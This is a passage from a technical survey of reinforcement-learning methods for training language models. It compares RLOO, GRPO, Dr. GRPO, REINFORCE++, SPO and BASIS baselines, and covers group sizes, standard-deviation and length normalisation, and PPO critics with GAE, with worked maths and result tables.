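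A much larger study, *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), found that the best number of responses per problem rose with the total budget of responses and then levelled off. It used about 120,000 GPU-hours to train three models of four to eight billion parameters, also with GRPO and its division by the standard deviation. In the main comparison every batch had 32 problems, so for a given budget, larger groups meant fewer updates. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 responses per problem was still best at the largest budgets, though the study tested groups of up to 2,048. On problems that the model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number levelled off at a smaller budget and was lower.

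The two findings can be reconciled. Under a constant learning rate, the bound in Zhou and colleagues' paper combines the distance still to go, which shrinks with every update, with a floor set by the noise in the gradient. A short run never gets near the floor, so small groups and many updates work best. A long run reaches it, and if the number of prompts per batch is fixed, only larger groups can lower it. Larger groups stop helping once differences between prompts account for most of the noise. This matches the learning curves that Cheng and colleagues report, in which small groups improve quickly and then flatten while large ones keep improving, though they attribute the levelling-off to the limits that a fixed model and a fixed set of problems place on what more sampling can achieve.

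When they instead fixed the total number of responses per update, the number of problems per batch made little difference within a moderate range. They advise favouring more problems when the budget allows only a few updates, and more responses per problem when it allows many.

The calculation so far assumes that every response takes the same amount of compute, but the first response to a prompt takes more than later ones because the model must first process the prompt. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* uses a bound on how well training carries over to new prompts to study how to divide compute between new prompts and more responses per prompt.

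When every response takes the same compute, the bound in that 2026 paper strongly favours sampling more prompts over sampling more responses per prompt. When reading a prompt takes a lot of compute, the best group size grows as the two-thirds power of the ratio between the compute for reading a prompt and the compute for generating a response. If that ratio rises eightfold, the best group size quadruples.

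### Is the expected reward the best baseline?

A short calculation shows that the expected reward is the baseline that minimises variance only under a certain condition. Much of the literature nevertheless treats it as the ideal that every baseline should approximate. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, describes the true value function as the baseline that minimises variance.

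For a single response, the gradient estimate is $(r-b)s$. Its average doesn't depend on $b$, so the least noisy baseline is the one that minimises $\mathbb E[(r-b)^2\|s\|^2]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb E\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\|s\|^2\big]},$$

an average of the rewards in which each response counts in proportion to the squared length of its score. A response with a long score moves the parameters a lot, so the baseline should fit its reward most closely.

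Now take the earlier policy with only two possible answers, whose scores are $1-p$ for the right one and $-p$ for the wrong one. Then $\mathbb E[s^2]=p(1-p)$ and $\mathbb E[r s^2]=p(1-p)^2$, so the best baseline is $1-p$, while the expected reward is $p$. The variance of the estimate from one sample is

$$p(1-p)\,(1-p-b)^2 .$$

At $p=0.9$ the true gradient is 0.09, and the three baselines compare as follows:

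| Baseline | Estimate if the answer is right (90%) | Estimate if it is wrong (10%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Expected reward, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.0576 |
| Minimum-variance, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

In this example, subtracting the expected reward makes the variance of the estimate 64 times as large as subtracting nothing. It shrinks the advantage of the common right answer, whose score is already small, and gives nearly full weight to the rare wrong answer, whose score is nine times as large. RLOO has the same problem because its baseline approximates the expected reward. With eight responses, its variance is about 0.0075, compared with 0.0001 for the average of eight estimates without a baseline.

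Zhou and colleagues' optimality theorem assumes that, among responses to the same prompt, the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the reward. The two-answer policy in the example violates this assumption, because the squared length is 0.01 for the right answer and 0.81 for the wrong one, so the reward determines it completely. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives the same condition. Zhou and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to the success of PPO and similar methods that use the value as a baseline. That success shows that the value is a useful baseline, but not that it gives the least noise.

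Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, prove that the value is the optimal baseline for a single sample when every action's score has the same length, a condition they expect hardly ever holds exactly. In the problems they tried, the value still usually reduced variance about as much as the optimal baseline did, but they also constructed cases where it does arbitrarily worse. For language models, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, found that the squared length of the score varies widely among responses in the same group.

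Computing those lengths exactly takes a separate gradient calculation for every response, so practical methods use a substitute. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of tokens. If the gradients of different tokens are roughly perpendicular and similar in size, the squared length of a response's score grows in proportion to its token count. The baseline is then an average of rewards weighted by response length. If half the responses are right with 1,000 tokens each and half are wrong with 3,000 tokens each, the weighted baseline is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

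Their baseline includes the response's own reward, so it is not a leave-one-out baseline. With equal weights, including that reward only shortens every step by the same factor, as the previous section showed. With length weights, it shortens the steps more for longer responses, so changing the learning rate cannot correct for it. Computing the weighted average from only the other responses would keep the estimate unbiased.

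Hao and colleagues compared this baseline with GRPO on mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt and fresh responses for every update. Their method's accuracy on a single attempt was 95.3% on MATH-500, against 95.1% for GRPO. It was 68.5% against 68.0% on the 2024 AIME (a US school competition), and 50.0% against 50.2% on the 2025 AIME. The largest gain was in the share of 2025 AIME problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, 85.3% against 81.3%, but the AIME has only 30 problems a year. Their method also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weighting.

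Length is a crude substitute because tokens differ greatly in how much they contribute. Li and colleagues instead use probabilities the model has already computed. For a token with probability $\pi(y_t)$, their measure is $1-2\pi(y_t)+\sum_v\pi(v)^2$, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there are only two possible tokens and they are equally likely, choosing either gives 0.5. If one has a probability of 99%, choosing it gives about 0.0002. A long response of mostly predictable tokens can therefore have a lower score than a short, uncertain one. Li and colleagues report that their method performs as well with groups of 4 as groups of 32 do, though its baseline also changes from token to token, which is a form of credit assignment within a response.

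Besides variance, the baseline can also affect which action the policy settles on. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, using the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly it changes the policy's probabilities. With the minimum-variance baseline, some runs settled permanently on the action worth 0.7. This happened because the baseline could fall below 0.7, and then every time the policy tried that action, the update made it more likely. A higher baseline with more variance guaranteed that the policy found the best action. Using the expected reward as the baseline also led to the best action in their runs, though sometimes slowly.

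Chung and colleagues note that actions with high rewards tend to have shorter score vectors (gradients of the log-probability) as training proceeds, which puts the expected reward above the minimum-variance baseline. Using the expected reward as the baseline therefore keeps the policy exploring for longer. The trap they describe requires intermediate rewards, such as those from a reward model, because with rewards of only 0 and 1, a baseline between the two never gives a wrong response a positive advantage.

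### When all rewards in a group agree

If every response in a group earns the same reward, every RLOO advantage is zero. For rewards of 0 and 1 this happens with probability

$$p^k+(1-p)^k .$$

| Success rate | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | $k=16$ | $k=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | about 0 |

At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contribute nothing to the gradient. This wastes samples but does not bias the gradient estimate. In the two-answer policy, the true gradient at $p=0.01$ is 0.0099. The 8% of groups with mixed rewards give an average estimate of 0.128, about 13 times too large, and averaging in the zeros from the other groups brings it back to 0.0099. The estimate has high variance because it is usually zero and occasionally large.

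The share of uniform groups can be misleading when comparing group sizes. Smaller groups are more likely to contain no successes, but 64 responses to prompts with a 1% success rate contain 0.64 successes on average, whether they form one group of 64 or eight groups of eight. A successful response also has the same average advantage, 0.99, in either case.

Cheng and colleagues found that large groups are essential on hard problems, where they helped the policy solve more problems at least once in several attempts. At an equal budget, every group size gives the same number of attempts per problem, so more attempts cannot fully explain the gain. Their experiments also suggest that problems interfere less with each other when groups are large.

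A critic does not solve the shortage of successes. Suppose a critic knew the success rate on each prompt exactly. A right response would get an advantage of $1-p$ and a wrong one $-p$, so even a group with only wrong responses would produce an update. But the average gradient divides between the two kinds of response as follows:

$$g=\underbrace{(1-p)\,g}_{\text{from right responses}}+\underbrace{p\,g}_{\text{from wrong responses}} .$$

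At a success rate of 1%, correct responses supply 99% of the gradient. Knowing that one response fails gives little information about which others would succeed. A critic that evaluates partial responses could reward a promising start in a failed attempt, but it would have to learn to recognize one from successes on other prompts or earlier in training. If the policy never succeeds on any similar problem, an accurate critic predicts zero everywhere and every advantage is zero.

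### Discarding uniform groups and steering the success rate

The simplest remedy is to replace uniform groups with groups from new prompts, as DAPO does. This keeps the number of useful groups constant as the policy improves, so the gradient does not get noisier when more prompts become too easy. It doesn't reduce the number of responses needed to find each useful group. At a success rate of 1%, the trainer must generate about 13 groups of eight, or 104 responses, to find one with mixed rewards.

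*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) avoids some of this sampling by dropping a prompt when a short probe finds only failures. Its method used about 22% fewer responses and 23% fewer tokens than DAPO-style sampling to fill a batch with the same number of mixed groups. Failed responses to hard prompts tend to be the longest, so dropping these prompts early saves a larger share of tokens than of responses.

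Stopping early biases the gradient because the decision to stop depends on the rewards. Under one simple rule, the trainer samples four responses and completes the group of eight only if at least one is right. In the two-answer policy, this halves the average gradient of a prompt with a 1% success rate but reduces that of a prompt with a 50% success rate by only 5%, so hard prompts lose weight relative to easy ones. Choosing prompts before sampling avoids this problem. One method that *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* uses for comparison predicts from past results which prompts the policy can partly solve. This changes the mix of prompts in the batch but leaves the gradient on each chosen prompt unbiased.

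A more ambitious approach is to change the success rate itself. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* for aiming at 50%, because several measures of useful feedback peak there. One is the chance that a group has mixed rewards. Another is the number of pairs with one right and one wrong response, which is 16 in a group of eight with four successes but only 7 with one success. A third is the average squared leave-one-out advantage, which is 0.33 and 0.14 in the same two cases.

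The squared advantage is an odd measure of useful feedback, since it includes the random part of the update and was used above to measure noise. The true gradient equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average score of right responses and that of wrong ones. The case for a 50% success rate still holds under the reasonable assumption that this difference stays about the same as $p$ changes. The squared gradient is then roughly proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$ and the noise to $p(1-p)$, so their ratio is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$ and peaks at one half. At a success rate of 10% the ratio is about a third of its maximum, and at 1% about a twenty-fifth.

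Zhu and colleagues reuse the beginnings of earlier responses to move prompts' success rates towards 50%. When one or two of eight attempts at a task succeed, their method replays the start of a successful attempt, and the current policy continues from there. When six or seven succeed, it replays the start of a failed attempt instead. A controller adjusts the length of the replayed part to keep the success rate of the continuations near 50%. The replayed tokens receive no gradient because the current policy did not choose them. The update therefore trains the policy to finish well from a given starting point, which is a different objective from succeeding on the original prompt.

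They tested the method on software repair, where each attempt takes many steps and a lot of computation. Both the method and its comparison run used leave-one-out advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, used PPO-style clipping, and discarded uniform groups. With the method, a 14-billion-parameter model matched the comparison run's best result on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, in 66 hours instead of 133. Its own best result was 29.5%, against 27.4% for the comparison run. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the method reached about the same level as its comparison run in 173 hours instead of 268. The scores are averaged over eight evaluations of each checkpoint but not over repeated training runs, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

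In a separate mathematics test with a four-billion-parameter model, training peaked after 211 steps without replay, 186 when the method only replayed the starts of successful attempts on hard problems, and 110 when it also made easy problems harder. Much of the speedup therefore came from problems the policy already solved most of the time. The method still gains nothing from tasks on which all eight attempts fail, because there is no successful attempt to replay.

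## GRPO and other baselines that need no critic

Most published experiments with group baselines used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its reasoning model R1. Like RLOO, GRPO samples $k$ responses to each prompt. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The original version also divides each response's loss by the number of tokens in that response. The subtraction is nearly the same as RLOO's, but the two divisions change what the policy learns.

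### Subtracting the group mean

Write $\bar r$ for the mean reward of the group. The rewards add up to $r_i+(k-1)b_i$, where $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline, so

$$r_i-\bar r=r_i-\frac{r_i+(k-1)b_i}{k}=\frac{k-1}{k}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

This holds for every response in every group, so with a fixed $k$ each gradient is RLOO's gradient times a constant. The constant hardly matters with Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, because Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size.

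The factor matters when group sizes vary, as explained earlier. It also matters when the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, as in GRPO, because the factor then shrinks the reward term but not the penalty. With $k=4$, the penalty acts as if its strength $\beta$ were a third larger. Putting the penalty inside the reward avoids this, because the factor then scales both.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

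With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages in two groups of four come out as follows:

| | One of four right: right / wrong | Two of four right: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 / −0.33 | 0.67 / −0.67 |
| Group mean subtracted | 0.75 / −0.25 | 0.50 / −0.50 |
| Then divided by the standard deviation | 1.73 / −0.58 | 1 / −1 |

The population standard deviations are 0.43 and 0.5. Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives 1.5 instead of 1.73. The first two rows differ by the same factor in both groups, but dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the first group's values by 2.3 and the second group's by 2, so no single learning rate can undo it.

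Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that GRPO's update is $\sigma(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$, where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average scores of its right and wrong responses. Without GRPO's division by $\sigma$, the update is $\sigma^2(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$. In a group of eight, having one success instead of four lowers the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.33 with the division and from 0.25 to 0.11 without it. So GRPO still learns most from evenly split groups, but it gives very easy and very hard prompts more relative weight than RLOO does.

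Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out which objective this corresponds to. In a very large group the standard deviation approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate, and the average update on a prompt becomes

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

RLOO raises the average of $p$ over the prompts, while GRPO with very large groups raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. An update can raise one average and lower the other. For example, if an update raises one prompt's success rate from 50% to 52% and lowers another's from 5% to 4%, the average success rate rises, but the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ falls because the first change adds 0.040 to the sum and the second subtracts 0.048.

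Real groups are much smaller, and there the effect is weaker. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for finite groups with rewards of 0 and 1. It shows that GRPO's average update on a prompt, before any division by length, is the true gradient times a positive weight. The direction for each prompt is therefore right, and only the balance between prompts shifts. Relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate, the formula gives these weights:

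| Success rate | RLOO | GRPO, $k=4$ | GRPO, $k=8$ | GRPO, $k=64$ | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 90% | 1 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1% or 99% | 1 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With two or three responses per group, this standard deviation is the same for every group that contains both correct and incorrect responses, so GRPO and RLOO differ only in step size. With eight responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives no prompt more than 1.43 times the weight it gives a prompt with a 50% success rate.

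Dividing by the standard deviation does more damage when rewards can take many values, because it removes the size of the differences between them. Four responses with rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70 get the same GRPO advantages as four with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Under RLOO, the best response gets an advantage of 0.01 in the first group and 1 in the second. *EFRame* (2025) describes a case where the reward includes a small bonus for brevity and every response in a group is wrong. The bonus alone then determines the advantages, so GRPO can strongly reward a wrong answer for being short. RLOO would also favour that answer, but only in proportion to the bonus.

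Dividing each group's advantages by a number computed from that group also cancels any weight that the whole group shares. In *ViRA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer the same question about several versions of a photograph, and they give a version more weight when the policy answers the other versions correctly. To keep these weights from cancelling, they divide by one number for the whole batch, which preserves the ratios between advantages.

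### The case for normalising

Dividing by the standard deviation makes updates independent of the reward's units, so the same learning rate works whether rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 100. It also evens out the variance of the advantages across success rates. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that a reward standardised with its true mean and standard deviation has a variance of 1 at any success rate. Without the division, and with the success rate as the baseline, the average squared advantage is about 25 times as large at a 50% success rate as at 1%.

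Another argument is that hard prompts need the extra weight. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, each reduced to a single log-odds parameter, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO kept improving on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them. But a language model's prompts share parameters, so extra weight on some reduces the influence of others. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division also at least doubles every update. A fair comparison therefore requires retuning the learning rate.

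The extra weight can also weaken a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses an idealised GRPO that finds the exact optimum under the penalty in every round. In this analysis, the log-odds of success after each round exceed the reference policy's by $1/(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)})$, where $p$ is the previous round's success rate. This gap is $2/\beta$ when $p$ is 50% and about $10/\beta$ when $p$ is 1%. Without the division by the standard deviation, it is $1/\beta$ for every prompt.

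The arcsine objective is an odd choice for emphasising hard prompts, however, because it gives a prompt with a 99% success rate the same extra weight as one with a 1% success rate. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that the objective raises the share of the gradient going to extreme prompts, both easy and hard, from 13.9% to 24.7%. Davis and Recht show that training only on the correct responses in each group comes close to maximising $\log p$, which favours only hard prompts. They see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. All of them have the same optimum if the model can solve every prompt, so the choice matters while training is incomplete or when the model cannot solve everything.

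### Dividing by the length of the response

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response, which divides the response's advantage by its length $L$. For a given response $L$ is fixed, so the REINFORCE identity applies to $(r-p)/L$ as it would to any reward. With a leave-one-out baseline, the average update is then the gradient of

$$\mathbb E\Big[\frac{r-p}{L}\Big],$$

with the $p$ inside the brackets held fixed. A right response in effect earns $(1-p)/L$ and a wrong one $-p/L$. At a success rate of 50%, a wrong answer costs 0.001 if it has 500 tokens and 0.00025 if it has 2,000. The policy can improve on this measure by making right answers shorter and wrong answers longer, without solving a single further problem. Unlike the division by the standard deviation, this can turn a prompt's average gradient in a wrong direction.

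*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and suggested that it explains part of the growth in response length that others had taken as a sign of emerging reasoning. Its method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and it divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of the response length. The resulting advantage is the RLOO advantage times $(k-1)/k$.

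They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer at first under both methods. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited their length and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. Accuracy was similar. Because the experiment removed both divisions together, it cannot show how much each contributed, though the derivation suggests that the length division caused the long wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler method, which also spreads a response's advantage over its tokens, produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong responses than when trained on right ones alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Dr. GRPO when response length gradually increases but accuracy does not.

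Liu and colleagues also found this division in the PPO code of all five open-source projects they checked, although PPO's formula does not contain it. A run labelled RLOO has the same bias if its software averages the loss over the tokens of each response.

### Baselines that need one sampled response per prompt

GRPO and RLOO both need several responses to every prompt to estimate its expected reward. Other methods estimate it without sampling several responses, and each relies on an assumption about how accurate its estimate is.

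**ReMax** generates one extra response greedily, always choosing the most probable token, and uses its reward as the baseline. The greedy response doesn't depend on the sampled one, so the gradient stays unbiased. ReMax assumes that the greedy response earns about the policy's average reward. At a success rate of 90%, the average squared advantage is 0.10 if the greedy response is right, close to the 0.09 that an exact baseline would give, but 0.90 if it is wrong. RLOO with two sampled responses gives 0.18 regardless of whether the greedy response is right. It also trains on both responses, whereas ReMax uses the greedy one only as a baseline.

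**REINFORCE++** (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its baseline from the whole batch. With one response per prompt, it subtracts the batch's mean reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation, which assumes that prompts are about equally difficult. A second version, for several responses per prompt, subtracts each group's mean before this step. If the groups are equal in size, the batch mean is then already zero, and the advantages are RLOO's multiplied by one number for the whole batch. Hu and colleagues prove that dividing by a group's own standard deviation gives a biased advantage. They list RLOO with GRPO among the methods that have this flaw, but their own formula for RLOO has no such division, so the proof does not apply to it.

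They compared the methods in preference tuning, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and training on 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, the results were:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Arena-Hard | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 greedy | 45.1 | 805 |
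| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

With one figure per method and no error bars, a gap of two points is weak evidence against RLOO.

The REINFORCE++ paper's mathematics tests give some support for scaling advantages across the whole batch. A seven-billion-parameter model learned to solve competition problems with Python, and its average accuracy over five competitions was 24.1% with the group-mean version of REINFORCE++, 22.6% with GRPO and 21.9% with PPO. Most of the lead over GRPO comes from the 2025 AIME. On the other four competitions, the group-mean version averaged 23.3% and GRPO 22.8%. The methods also applied the KL penalty differently, so the scaling may not explain the whole difference.

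Another test used only the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME for training. GRPO reached 95% on those problems and 0% on the 2025 AIME, while REINFORCE++ with several responses per prompt reached 71% and 2.5%. The paper also reports that REINFORCE++ solved 40% of the 2025 problems at least once in 16 attempts. This figure needs confirmation, because a 2.5% success rate allows at most 40%, and only if no problem was solved more than once in its 16 attempts. Hu and colleagues also cite larger-scale support from ScaleRL, a study with experiments of 16,000 GPU-hours. They say it found scaling by the batch slightly better than scaling by the group in both efficiency and final performance.

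**Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO)** keeps a running count of successes and failures for each prompt and uses the success rate so far as the baseline. It discounts older results more when the policy has changed a lot since its last visit to the prompt, so the count covers roughly the last 8 to 25 responses. SPO adds the current response to the count only after computing its advantage, which keeps the baseline independent of that response. The method assumes that prompts come back often and that success rates change slowly between visits. An outdated count adds noise but not bias. If it gives 40% when the true rate is 60%, the average squared advantage is a sixth higher than with an exact baseline. RLOO's imprecise baseline causes the same increase with groups of seven.

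The paper compared SPO with GRPO on an eight-billion-parameter model that could use Python, with 2,048 responses per step. GRPO drew them from 256 prompts and SPO from 2,048. Averaged over five mathematics competitions, the most common answer among 32 attempts was right 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. Single-attempt accuracy, which both methods train, was almost equal at 56.0% and 55.7%. SPO also chose its prompts by estimated difficulty and scaled advantages over the batch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline. In separate tests in a smaller setting, accuracy fell sharply without the baseline. Leaving out the eight responses per prompt used to initialize it made early training unstable and lowered the final result.

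SPO's reported speedup of 4.35 times comes from a simulation of agent tasks in which some attempts take far longer than others. SPO does not have to wait for a whole group, but the simulated trainer also started 48 attempts and used only the first 24 to finish. Part of the speedup therefore comes from leaving out slow attempts, which biases the gradient if the trainer never uses them.

**BASIS** combines earlier measurements with information from other prompts. Before training, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, sample 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and record its success rate $\hat p$. During training they estimate the current rate by raising the log-odds of $\hat p$ by the same amount for every prompt, an amount they refit at each step. They then correct the estimate $\hat V_i$ for prompt $i$ by comparing the rewards of the other prompts in the batch with their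 own estimates:

$$b_i=\hat V_i\;\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\hat V_j r_j/\hat\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{j\ne i}\hat V_j^2/\hat\sigma_j^2},\qquad \hat\sigma_j^2=\hat V_j(1-\hat V_j).$$

If the other prompts do 10% better than predicted, the baseline for prompt $i$ rises by about 10%. The method assumes that progress on some prompts predicts progress on the rest. It leaves out the prompt's own reward, but the refitting step uses the whole batch, so the baseline is not strictly independent of that reward. Gong and colleagues suggest refitting on the previous batch to fix this. Prompts with an estimate of almost exactly 0 or 1 get a baseline of zero, which is a poor choice for a prompt that the model always solves.

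BASIS had a 69% lower squared error than the batch mean when both were compared with success rates measured from 256 responses per prompt. Its error was also lower than that of a group mean over eight responses. RLOO's baseline had a larger error than the group mean because it averages one response fewer. Yet the two give the same update apart from step size, so a baseline's error is a poor guide to gradient quality when the baseline includes the response's own reward.

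Gong and colleagues then trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with 512 responses per step. They combined each baseline with three update rules: GRPO's clipped token ratios, GPG, which drops the ratios, and GSPO, which uses a single ratio for the whole response. BASIS ran for 150 steps and the others for 300. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent, was:

| Update rule | Group mean, $k=8$ | No baseline, $k=1$ | Batch mean, $k=1$ | BASIS, $k=1$ |
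|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 19.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| GPG | 49.2 | 22.7 | 46.3 | 48.3 |
| GSPO | 50.2 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 48.1 |

BASIS came close to the eight-response runs in about half the training time. Under GSPO it fell behind the simple batch mean, and even using no baseline lowered the score by only about four points, so the harm from a poor baseline depends heavily on the rest of the algorithm. The training times exclude the initial sampling. For 17,398 prompts, this sampling produced about 1.1 million responses, seven times as many as an eight-response run generated during training. It took a few hours on the same machine, and other runs from the same starting model can reuse the results.

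Refining the baseline within a group has improved accuracy little so far. *One Offset, Two Directions* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2026) divided each group by solution strategy and shifted the baseline for each. The better of its two variants raised single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 30.2% to 31.8% for one model, but ordinary GRPO, without assigned strategies, reached 31.6%.

### Which findings about GRPO apply to RLOO

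Findings about GRPO carry over to RLOO if they depend only on comparing responses within a group of fixed size. These include findings about groups with equal rewards, waiting for the slowest response, and the lack of credit for individual steps. Findings that depend on what GRPO divides by do not carry over, so those about response length, which prompts improve most, small bonus rewards, and the best learning rate or KL strength need a separate test with RLOO.

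GRPO and leave-one-out should usually reach similar overall accuracy when rewards are 0 or 1 and groups are small, because their weights then differ little. In a test by Lin and colleagues with the same data and reward, a model trained using leave-one-out advantages with a batch-wide scale solved 58.7% of 762 sets of images, and one trained using GRPO solved 59.3%, a gap well within sampling error. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right or only wrong responses, and the pattern held when the experiment was repeated with Liu and colleagues' correction for length.

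Cheng and colleagues found that hard problems benefit from very large groups, but they used GRPO with its division by the standard deviation. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, going from 8 to 64 responses also multiplies GRPO's average update by about 2.6, whereas RLOO's stays the same. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the larger update.

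## How a PPO critic estimates advantages, and how it fails

RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. A critic can give each token its own advantage because it predicts the final reward anew at every token. Those predictions are often wrong, and a setting called λ determines how much their errors affect the gradient. Much of PPO's early trouble with long reasoning came from a value of λ that engineers had carried over from work on simulated robots and video games.

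### Building and training a critic

A critic for a language model is usually a second copy of the model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At position $t$, the critic reads $s_t$, which consists of the prompt and the response tokens before position $t$, and outputs $V_\phi(s_t)$, its prediction of the final reward. One pass over a finished response produces the predictions for all its positions.

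In the simplest form of training, every position has the same target, the reward $R$ that the response received at the end. For a response of $T$ tokens the loss is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\phi(s_t)-R\big)^2 .$$

Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of its targets, and the average final reward from a given point is the value function. The final reward is therefore a suitable target at every token, even though a response can go wrong from one token to the next. However, a long partial response almost never occurs twice, so the critic is trained on only one outcome for it, 0 or 1, and has to learn the average from similar responses.

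Projects differ in how they initialize the critic's weights. In preference tuning, engineers often started from the reward model, which already output a single number. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open-source project that trained reasoning models with PPO, instead started from the untuned language model with a randomly initialized last layer. The project updated the critic 12 times for each policy update.

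### From one-step errors to GAE

The basic quantity is the *one-step prediction error*, the change in the critic's prediction after the policy adds a token:

$$\delta_t=V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)\quad\text{for } t<T,\qquad \delta_T=R-V_\phi(s_T).$$

At the last token the actual reward takes the place of the next prediction. If the critic were exact, $\delta_t$ would be the true advantage of token $t$. Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues developed on simulated robots, adds up the current and later errors with shrinking weights:

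$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The general formula also has a discount factor for delayed rewards. Language-model training normally sets it to 1, because a lower value biases the gradient even with a perfect critic.

In the worked example from the first section, a good substitution raised the true value from 0.5 to 0.8, an arithmetic error lowered it to 0.1, and the response then ended with a reward of 0. Suppose an imperfect critic predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 at those three points. Treating each step as one token gives these advantages:

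| | Good substitution | Arithmetic error | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| GAE, λ = 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| GAE, λ = 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| GAE, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

With λ = 1, the good substitution gets an advantage estimate of −0.5 because this response failed. But 80% of continuations from the same point would succeed, so over many samples the estimate would average 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is the true advantage. With λ = 0, the estimate is always 0.1. Its sign is correct from the first sample, but more sampling never brings it closer to 0.3.

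The same thing holds in general. If $n$ tokens follow token $t$, the GAE formula rearranges to

$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{n}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lambda^{k-1}V_\phi(s_{t+k})-V_\phi(s_t).$$

The first term is the actual reward, weighted by $\lambda^n$. The critic's later predictions share the remaining weight, $1-\lambda^n$. The last term is a baseline.

At λ = 1 the middle term vanishes and the advantage is $R-V_\phi(s_t)$. Subtracting $V_\phi(s_t)$ adds no bias, however inaccurate the critic is, because the prediction depends only on the tokens before $t$. This holds provided the software computes the advantages before training the critic on the same responses. An inaccurate critic still adds noise. On a prompt with a 10% success rate, a critic that always predicts 0.9 makes the average squared advantage 0.73, compared with 0.09 for an exact baseline and 0.10 for no baseline.

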